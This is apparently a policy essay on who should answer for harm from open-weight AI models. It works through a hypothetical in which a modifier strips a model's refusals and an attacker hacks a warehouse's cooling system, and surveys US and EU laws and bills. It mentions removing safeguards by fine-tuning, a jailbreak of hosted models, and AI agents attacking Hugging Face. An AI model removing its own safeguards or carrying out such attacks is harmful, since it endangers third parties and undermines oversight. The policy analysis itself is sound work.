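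They also suggest a way to divide the blame. Investigators would run the original model again to see whether it produces the same harmful output. If it does not, they could reasonably blame the modifier. Open weights make this unusually easy, since anyone can download the original. But the method would give the wrong answer in Dunn's case. Alder's original refuses Crane's request, so Brook would take all the blame, although the ability to hack came from Alder. Investigators would first have to remove the original's refusals, as OpenAI did in its worst-case tests.

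Hacker and Holweg are more persuasive about accidents. If a company adapts a model to give mental health advice and its training leaves out warning signs of suicide, the company chose that use and was best placed to test the model for it. They would generally hold the original developer responsible for such a failure only in narrow cases, such as when the developer failed to warn of a limitation it knew about.

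### What did California's vetoed bill require?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill dealt with published weights more directly than later state laws did.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Their developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training began, they also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

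Open-weight developers could not have shut down everyone's copies, so the definition of a full shutdown covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. On day 30, Alder could have complied by switching off its own servers while Crane's copy kept running. This limit made the shutdown duty possible to fulfil but left it with almost no effect on an open-weight model.

SB 1047 focused more on derivatives and would have kept the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the modifier spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Alder would have had to take reasonable care that versions like Brook's did not cause a critical harm. If it failed and people were hurt, the state's attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, which would be at most $10 million for a model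 that had just reached the threshold. Ordinary victims could not have sued under the bill.

The EU's threshold for modifiers is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, close to California's earlier threshold. California would have explicitly required the original developer to consider models modified with less computing power than this, whereas the EU guidelines mainly establish that the modifier of such a model has no duties.

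Supporters of SB 1047 thought the burden belonged on the original model's developer. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, which discusses an early draft, disputed the claim that the bill would outlaw open models, noting that most are derivatives and so faced no requirements. Meta would have to address the safety of anything built on its largest Llama 3 model. *Thoughts on SB 1047* described the bill as a de facto ban on openly releasing models with hazardous capabilities, but considered this a reasonable trade-off if legislators set the threshold for hazardous capabilities correctly.

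Both are largely right. Small developers and hobbyists had little to fear, but a company with a very large and dangerous model could hardly have claimed reasonable care if its only safeguard was refusals that anyone could remove. It might have had a good case if it had filtered the training data and tested whether the filtering survived an attack.

Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. His criticism is fair for biology. For example, the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained had at most 3 billion weights.

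### What have the states enacted?

California replaced SB 1047 a year later with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology companies lobbied to weaken SB 53 and that the legislature traded away safety and liability provisions.

The remaining law mainly requires transparency. Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

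SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people modify or copy it, so posting the weights triggers the same duty to report as opening an API. As a modifier, Brook has no duties, because modifiers count as developers only if they use 10²⁶ operations of their own. Many open-weight developers would also fall below the threshold, or have too little revenue for the stricter duties to apply.

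After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One kind of reportable incident is *unauthorised* access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. That description doesn't fit a model whose licence allows anyone to modify it. A catastrophic attack would still be reportable, but the developer of a downloaded model might learn of it from the news. The law doesn't require the developer to shut down or recall a model.

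Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. The original bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have applied directly to the decision to publish weights, but the amendments dropped that rule. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since become the third state with such a law and describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

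None of this would compensate Dunn. California's AB 316 might help a little. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to Alder, Brook and Crane, but Alder could still make the arguments it would most want to make: that it could not foresee the attack, or that its model did not cause the loss.

### What is Congress considering?

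No federal statute sets rules for frontier AI yet, but members of Congress have proposed several since the summer of 2026. The proposals differ in whether they would regulate models before release, regulate them after release, or rely on lawsuits.

#### Blocking a release

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before each release. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and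 Don Beyer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), two Republicans led the July version with Trahan's support. That version scaled duties to the developer's size and aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely copied the states' requirements, but its definition of a safety incident was broader because it did not require actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. This is an improvement for open weights, since a developer could have to report a dangerous flaw on day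 30 even if no one had exploited it.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws. The bill would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

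A threshold like that could miss most open-weight models. If they continue to trail the best closed models by several months, they may never be among the most advanced when released, even if their capabilities would have brought a closed model under the rules a year earlier. A threshold set at a fixed level of dangerous capability would avoid this problem.

#### The "kill switch" bill

On 23 July, days after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for a company without a working switch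 and $20 million a day for one that disobeyed a shutdown order.

The effect of a shutdown duty on open weights depends on which copies the company must be able to stop. If the duty covers only copies under the company's control, as in SB 1047, Alder can comply by switching off its servers, but the emergency may continue on other people's machines. If it covers every copy, Alder cannot comply, and penalties of $20 million a day would use up its $5 billion in assets in 250 days. No sensible company would publish the weights of a covered model under that rule, so it would amount to a ban.

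Roll Call reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The agency could therefore decide whether developers may publish the weights of powerful models, although the bill's supporters present it as a way to keep control of systems that companies run.

#### Making developers easier to sue

Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and to make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* likewise reports that it would help victims seek damages from developers.

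The proposal addresses a problem Dunn has as a third party, but what it covers depends on whose agent did the damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were plainly OpenAI's, because OpenAI ran them. If Crane connects a downloaded model to hacking software, a court might call the result Crane's agent. A statute could treat it as the developer's agent too, but Dunn would still have to prove which model it was.

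Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that other senators, in a bipartisan effort, want to impose civil and criminal liability for misuse on both makers and users of advanced models. Unlike damages, the threat of prison can deter a developer or modifier who has no money.

#### Would the SAFE AI Act end open release?

One objection to the SAFE AI Act is that it would make developers liable for later fine-tuned versions of their models, and that no developer could then afford to publish weights. Hashim and colleagues summarise the Act's liability rule as covering unintended actions that developers' models take against third parties. The Hugging Face attack is an example of such an action.

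Unlike in that example, Crane intended the attack and used Brook's version of the model. Alder would be liable only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer, and if a developer's models include derivatives that strangers make. In that case, Alder would be responsible for every derivative for as long as copies exist, though it could not monitor them or charge anyone for the risk. The objection would then be correct for any model capable of serious damage.

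If either term has a narrower meaning, Alder would not have to pay for Crane's attack. It might still have to pay if someone downloaded the original model and gave it a harmless task, and the model broke into another company's network. That would be a real burden, but better training and testing before release can reduce it, and it would matter little for the many open-weight models too weak to break into anything.

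The bill's rules on release may threaten open weights more than its liability rule does. If the government's evaluators tested an open-weight model with its refusals removed, as they should, the model could fail a safety standard that it would pass as a hosted service. The most capable models might then be available only through their developers' servers. Most of the models on Hugging Face would be unaffected.

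Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the power to stop models as "targeted emergency authority" for cases of serious and immediate danger. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that officials would stop ordinary releases, but it does not answer the objection about fine-tuned versions, since the statement mentions neither derivatives nor open weights. Maloy argues that companies should show they have prepared carefully before a system goes into wide use, and Beyer invites experts to comment on the proposal. The sponsors released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and can still define "derivatives" and "open weights" before they introduce the bill.

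Another weakness is that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, as Hashim and colleagues point out, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones in hacking ability, anyone will be able to download a model as capable at hacking as today's best closed ones long before those measures take effect.

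### Does the federal safety review cover open weights?

The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review for new AI models that apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy reports that little else about the programme is public. The exclusion seems to follow a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, after some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models. The officials wanted to retaliate for the alleged use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

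MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks exempting them from review is a mistake. MacCarthy rejects the common argument that testing an open-weight model is pointless because modifiers can remove its safeguards within minutes. People can defeat the safeguards on closed models too, MacCarthy replies, and this is no reason to exempt models from review. A stronger reply is that reviewers can test what a model does without its safeguards, which is what the government would most need to know before the weights are public. MacCarthy also argues that the exemption gives up leverage in talks with China, since the United States could demand safety reviews as a condition of access to its market.

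The government can do much more to restrict a hosted model than an open-weight one. Roll Call reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restriction. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would at most have stopped new downloads from the company's own page.

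A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor who starts work after a model's weights are public can improve only the next release.

### The main texts compared

| Law or proposal | Who pays, and to whom | Is open release exempt? | Who answers for a derivative? | What must the developer do after release? |
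|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturer compensates injured individuals | Only if non-commercial | A commercial modifier, if the change is substantial | Supply safety updates within its control, or risk liability |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developer pays fines to the authorities | Partly, unless the model poses systemic risk | Modifier, above a third of the original computing power | For systemic-risk models, report serious incidents and obey orders to restrict, withdraw or recall |
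| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developer pays penalties to the state | No | Original developer, unless the modifier spent over $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Be able to shut down copies it controls |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer pays penalties to the state | No | Nobody, unless the modifier used over 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
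| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer pays penalties to the state | No | Much as in California | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer pays third parties, and civil penalties to the government | The sponsors have announced no exemption | Depends on what counts as a developer's model | Obey emergency orders |
| "Kill switch" bill (introduced) | Company pays daily penalties to the government | A federal agency would decide | A federal agency would decide | Shut down or limit the model when ordered |

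## Who else can be made responsible, and what could each of them stop?

A regulator can block the release of a dangerous model's weights. After release, hosts, cloud companies, deployers and the owners of vulnerable systems can each prevent some of the harm. None of them can control what someone does with a downloaded copy on a private machine, so the measures that still work against that person are mostly those that protect the target.

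Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal and favours open weights, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party answer for its own decisions, and that users answer for deliberate misuse. He observes that publishing weights divides control that a hosting company would otherwise keep. The developer decides how to train, test and release the model, a host decides what to distribute, and whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the model can reach.

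Road safety already divides responsibility among several parties. Manufacturers certify that cars meet safety standards, and drivers have to pass a test. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer instead of refusing can be liable if the customer then hurts someone.

### Testing and blocking models before release

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes that advance regulation is needed as well as damages, because courts can't solve the problems of hidden dangers and insolvent developers by changing the liability rule. Legislators could add penalties, for instance for a developer that skipped a precaution that a comparable company was already using and that would plausibly have prevented a catastrophe. That might make OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss the minimum for similar companies. But Ramakrishnan doesn't think penalties can replace independent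 checks.

Independent testers are hard to find. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the main testing organisations and make up much of their staff, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still have shares or options in those companies. The organisations also rely on the companies' goodwill for access to models, so they could lose their next assignment if they write a harsh report. A legal right of access would solve the problem of relying on goodwill. Having the government choose the tester would help with the conflict of interest, because a developer could not look for a lenient one.

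Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A regulator might have to block nearly every powerful model if developers had to prove safety, but some dangerous models would get through if officials had to prove danger.

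Buytaert argues that officials should block a release only if they can show, with clear evidence, that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Catastrophic means mass casualties or something comparable, so Dunn's spoiled stock would not count. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but expected that one eventually would be.

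That standard is sensible for a permanent ban, but officials should need less evidence to postpone a release for three months. They can rarely know whether another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, and they can't reverse a mistaken decision to allow release.

Tse and colleagues propose basing the release decision on the model's risk. Under their framework, the developer publishes the weights if even a maliciously modified version would pose an acceptable risk. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer begins with vetted users or a hosted service. If the model crosses a red line, such as giving serious help with a biological attack, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues would set the limits lower than for hosted models, because a capability that is acceptable behind an API may not be once people can fine-tune the model. But their framework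 is voluntary. Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards but have not created a clear mechanism for doing it.

#### Cost, capture and concentrated power

The technology investor David Sacks says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a DMV for AI, a comparison to the American state offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). One worry about such a system is cost. A $2 million test would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but double the cost of a $2 million one. Exempting models with little dangerous capability would spare most small developers, but someone would still need a cheap way to identify those models.

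Buytaert also warns that rules that only the largest companies can meet would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer. Those companies know the most about the technology, so officials would depend on their advice when writing the tests. A developer of open-weight models might then face standards that competitors with closed models helped to design.

Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but told Fortune that open models only partly solve this, because people still need computing power to train and run them. He wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. He is right about computing power, but a company with a copy of the weights can at least move the model to another cloud provider, which a customer of a hosted model can't do.

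American constitutional law may also limit licensing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since people can't read them the way programmers read code. Clear criteria, short deadlines and quick court review would be worth having even if weights aren't speech, because otherwise an agency could block a model by never answering the application.

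### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a public argument about how far governments should go. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation (training a model on another's outputs). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to the legal publication Lawfare, which also mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

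On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The list of signatories later grew to more than 230, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, argues that the test of American leadership is whether the country builds "a strong, open ecosystem", not whether it has one frontier model. It says open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices, and would give Americans more control over technology they rely on.

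Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Quartz (2026) reports that he supported mandatory safety testing for all capable models, open or closed, and said that protectionist bans would not address his most serious security concerns. Willison (2026) quotes those concerns, which include authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States and people misusing models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Companies that host the models being copied can help stop it, because distillers have to send them requests.

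Neither document supports a ban on Chinese models as such. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) would apply the same mandatory safety testing to Chinese models as to any others. MacCarthy's later article on the federal safety review adds that such reviews would be ineffective unless governments also banned the dangerous models that failed. Amodei's position therefore implies some restrictions on open weights, even though he opposes a general ban.

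MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is right that a ban would not stop criminals from using a model already online. But keeping a faulty model out of hospitals and banks would prevent accidents, and a ban on publication could stop an American developer from posting weights it has not yet released.

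### Where export controls can act

Export controls let a government require a licence before goods or technology go abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. An effective chokepoint must involve something people can't easily copy, or come before anyone has a copy.

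A government could act before the weights are published. Posting weights on a public site makes them available in nearly every country, so a government could treat it as an export to all of them. *Policy Approaches*, from a 2024 report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, lists export controls on widely available weights as a possible restriction, along with bans on wide distribution and licences for firms that receive weights.

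In January 2025, the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted open-weight ones. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a closed model built on an open-weight one could still need a licence if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. A company could therefore avoid the licence by publishing the new model's weights. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release could exempt more closed models.

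The government does not enforce that rule, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government first used export controls on an AI model in its June 2026 order against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 a day later under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. The American order did not affect that model.

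It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department traditionally looks for the transfer of something like source code, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Publishing weights is much closer to a transfer, because recipients get the technology itself. The legal theory that access is an export therefore fits open weights better than hosted models, but officials can enforce an order only against a company that still controls access.

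Chips are another point of control because, unlike model weights, they can't be downloaded. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that controls have expanded to remote cloud computing. Such controls could limit a foreign laboratory's ability to train the next large model, or a criminal group's ability to run many copies of an existing one. They would not stop someone from running a small model on a computer they already own.

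### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways governments could deal with risky modifications: regulate the people who modify models, require the original developer to reduce the risk, or add no new regulations and instead clarify how tort law applies or publish voluntary guidance.

Rules for the original developer would cover fewer companies, most of them with money and expertise. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many possible duties, such as monitoring fine-tuning and cutting off offenders, are impractical for open weights. A developer can still test likely modifications before release and leave a safety margin for ones it didn't foresee. If the rules covered only the original developer, a company could evade them by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it isn't allowed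 to do itself.

Regulating modifiers directly would let officials act against the subsidiary and Brook. Williams and colleagues are cautious about this because there are thousands of modifiers, ranging from students to multinationals. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, some of which would give up or ignore the rules. Modifiers may also not know they have weakened a safeguard, though those who have the weights can check more easily than those who fine-tune through an API.

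Williams and colleagues would therefore start with guidance, put duties on the original developers, and watch whether modified models cause enough harm to justify further duties. If they do, the new duties would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model, and only if they knowingly change its safeguards significantly or have other reason to think the modified model might pose an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer or a large gain in the model's ability at dangerous tasks. Modifiers covered by these duties would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

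This test could cover modifications like Brook's, which the EU's computing threshold misses. It would still miss Brook if Alder's model fell outside the regulations. An anonymous modifier is also unlikely to register, but hosts could still use registration as a simple rule and refuse to distribute modified versions of regulated models unless the modifier had registered.

### What hosts can screen and remove

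Buytaert would make hosts responsible for recording where each model came from and for checking that files match their descriptions. When a researcher finds a flaw in Alder's model on day 30, the host could use that record to find the derivatives on its site and contact the accounts that posted them. Hugging Face also lets developers require users to log in and share contact details before downloading. If Alder had chosen this setting, it could warn the people who downloaded the model there, but not those who got copies elsewhere.

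Hosts can also refuse or remove models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* reports on an April 2024 workshop held with GitHub, where participants divided the work of preventing nonconsensual sexual images. Model developers would screen training data, hosts would enforce rules against models tailored to make such images, and application developers would add detection and a way for users to report abuse. Social media sites could limit the spread of any images that got through.

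Hosts can judge a model built to produce abuse imagery more easily than one with its refusals removed. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in, they needed a model that would discuss an attack. If hosts had to remove every model that answers questions about hacking, defenders would lose useful tools. Screening each upload would also be expensive, and a quick test might miss an ability that appears only with the right prompt.

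A duty that begins when the host receives a credible warning would be more workable, much like a bar's duty when it can see that a customer is drunk. Suppose a security company tells the host that criminals are using Brook's version. The host would have to investigate promptly and remove the model if the report was right. People could still get it by torrent or from a less careful site, as they did with earlier models. But Crane doesn't know how to retrain a model and depends on other people's work, so making Brook's version harder to find might have stopped Crane.

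### Cloud companies and private computers

People who lack the computers to run or retrain a large model can rent them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Identity checks would make it harder for a known criminal to rent hundreds of processors and leave investigators a record.

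The checks catch less misuse of smaller models. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with 754 billion weights takes up 377 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But a model with 20 billion weights needs only about 10 gigabytes when compressed the same way, so it can run on a good gaming computer without a cloud company.

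Brook's retraining would be hard to spot even on rented machines. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. A cloud company can see who is paying and how many processors they use, but it can't easily tell whether a small job teaches a model medicine or removes its refusals. It could find out by inspecting customers' data, but many hospitals and businesses use open weights to keep that data private.

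Cloud companies can do more when they run the model themselves and sell access to it. Partnership on AI observes that such a service may be able to monitor use much as an application developer can. A duty to watch for attacks makes sense for these services, whoever trained the model. DeepSeek ran such a service in the Zhuhai case, and so does any company that sells access to DeepSeek's weights.

### Deployers and users

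Much of the risk from an AI agent comes from the permissions people give it. Buytaert gives the example of a coding agent that proposes a database command. Whether the command runs depends on the tools the agent has and the access the computer and database allow. A deployer can keep a log, make sure staff can undo changes, and require a person to approve deletions.

These duties suit open weights because they don't depend on controlling the model. A hospital that adapts Alder's model can stop it from changing prescriptions without a doctor's approval, even if Alder has closed. Regulators can also find the hospital and inspect its records. Approval is less useful if the doctor has to confirm 200 suggestions a day and stops reading them, so a rule should require it only for actions that could do serious harm.

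Permissions don't prevent harm when the deployer intends it. Crane, for example, gave the attack software every permission it needed. Partnership on AI similarly distinguishes reckless use, which product-safety rules can reduce, from deliberate misuse, which may also require public-safety measures such as controls on biological materials.

Criminal law already covers what Crane did. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer and deliberately damage it, whoever or whatever wrote the program. Prosecutors would not have to show which model Crane used, but they would have to find Crane and might need another country's help to make an arrest.

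Legislators can also outlaw some models. Williams and colleagues describe a British bill that would create an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Police could then act against a modifier before anyone had made an image, and hosts would have a clear reason to remove the model. This offence is easier to justify than a similar one for hacking models, because defenders use those too. For hacking models, prosecutors should have to prove that the modifier meant to help criminals.

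### Protection that doesn't depend on finding a defendant

#### Repairing vulnerable systems

Crane needed a way into Dunn's cooling system. If Dunn had installed an update that closed the flaw, or had disconnected the controls from the internet, the attack would probably have failed whichever model Crane used. In the Zhuhai case, updated software and restrictive settings helped defeat the automated attacks without anyone having to identify the attacker.

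Repairing a flaw can take longer than exploiting it. Industrial equipment may stay in use for decades, its manufacturer may have closed, and a food warehouse can't switch off its cooling for an afternoon without planning. Publishing an update can also show attackers where the flaw is. This is a good reason for staged release. If security companies can use a model for three months before the public gets the weights, they can find and repair some flaws first.

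The law can also place duties on whoever made the vulnerable product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for manufacturers of products with digital elements, which would include an internet-connected cooling controller. The controller's manufacturer is much easier to identify than Crane, and it can supply the repair.

#### Screening orders for DNA

Someone trying to make a virus from its genetic sequence would probably order DNA from a DNA synthesis company. The company can compare the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Tse and colleagues list mandatory screening among the measures that would make society more resilient to AI misuse.

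Screening DNA orders works whether the customer got instructions from an open-weight model, a hosted one or a textbook. It fails if the customer can use a supplier that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies so that no piece looks dangerous, or make the DNA on their own machine. AI tools for designing proteins may also produce dangerous sequences that differ too much from known ones for the screening software to recognise. A legal duty on every supplier, and on the makers of those machines, would close some of these gaps, but other kinds of attack need their own defences.

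#### Compensation funds

A fund could pay victims when nobody can identify a responsible party or collect from one. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund draws on a tax on oil and can pay for clean-up and damage when the source of a spill is unknown. A similar fund for AI could pay Dunn without proof of which model Crane used.

Legislators would have to decide whom to charge. A tax on model sales would miss developers that give their weights away, whereas a levy on AI computing would also cover much of the domestic use of foreign models. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report that large American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. A 0.1 per cent levy on that spending would raise about $700 million a year. The fund could pay for many losses like Dunn's, but it would take more than 70 years to raise the $50 billion that the disaster in the earlier example might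 cost.

A compensation fund does little to prevent harm, because everyone pays the same levy however carefully they behave, and owners who expect compensation may put less effort into security. The fund could require claimants to have taken basic precautions, and could sue the attacker or developer if evidence emerged later. It would work best where tort law can't deliver compensation, alongside other rules that make people take care.

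### Who could have saved Dunn's stock?

Several people and companies had a chance to stop the attack on Dunn's warehouse, at different moments.

| Moment | Who could have acted | What might have stopped the attack | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Alder publishes | Alder, or a regulator able to block the release | Filtering hacking material, vetting the first users, or keeping the model hosted | Crane might have found another model just as good |
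| Brook retrains the model | Brook, or a cloud company if Brook rents computers | Brook could have left the refusals in place | Brook wants them gone, and the job looks ordinary |
| Brook posts the new version | The host | Rejecting it, or removing it after a warning | Brook could post it elsewhere |
| Crane runs the model | Crane, or a company that runs it for Crane | Blocking the requests and closing the account | Crane can use a private computer |
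| Crane attacks the warehouse | Crane, Dunn, or the maker of the cooling system | Repairing the flaw, or requiring someone on site to confirm a shutdown | Neither Dunn nor the maker may know about the flaw |

Buytaert's principle assigns responsibility according to control. Crane therefore bears the most, because Crane could have stopped at any point before the attack. Brook comes next, having chosen to remove the refusals and share the result. Both conclusions are fair, but they won't help Dunn if Crane and Brook are anonymous or have no money.

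Of the parties a court or regulator could easily find, Alder had the most control before release, because it could have kept its model's hacking ability from both Brook and Crane. After release, the host had more control than Alder, but only over copies on its own site. The host would deserve more of the blame if Alder had tested the model properly and the host had ignored a warning about Brook's version. Most of the blame should fall on Alder if it had published a model it knew to be dangerous and the host had received no warning.

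The principle is awkward when applied to Dunn, who had one of the last chances to prevent the loss. Buytaert says control is not the only thing that matters, and it would be unjust to make Dunn bear the whole loss for missing an update. Most American states would instead reduce Dunn's damages by Dunn's share of the fault. A small business is also less able to find a flaw than the company that made the cooling system, so the manufacturer should bear the heavier duty.

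Someone who has lost control of the model may still be able to prevent harm if they learn of a danger in time. If Alder learns of the flaw on day 30 and the attack comes on day 60, a private warning to the maker of the cooling system could still save the stock. Alder should therefore have a duty to warn the manufacturer, and the manufacturer a duty to act on the warning, while Dunn still has time to install the repair.
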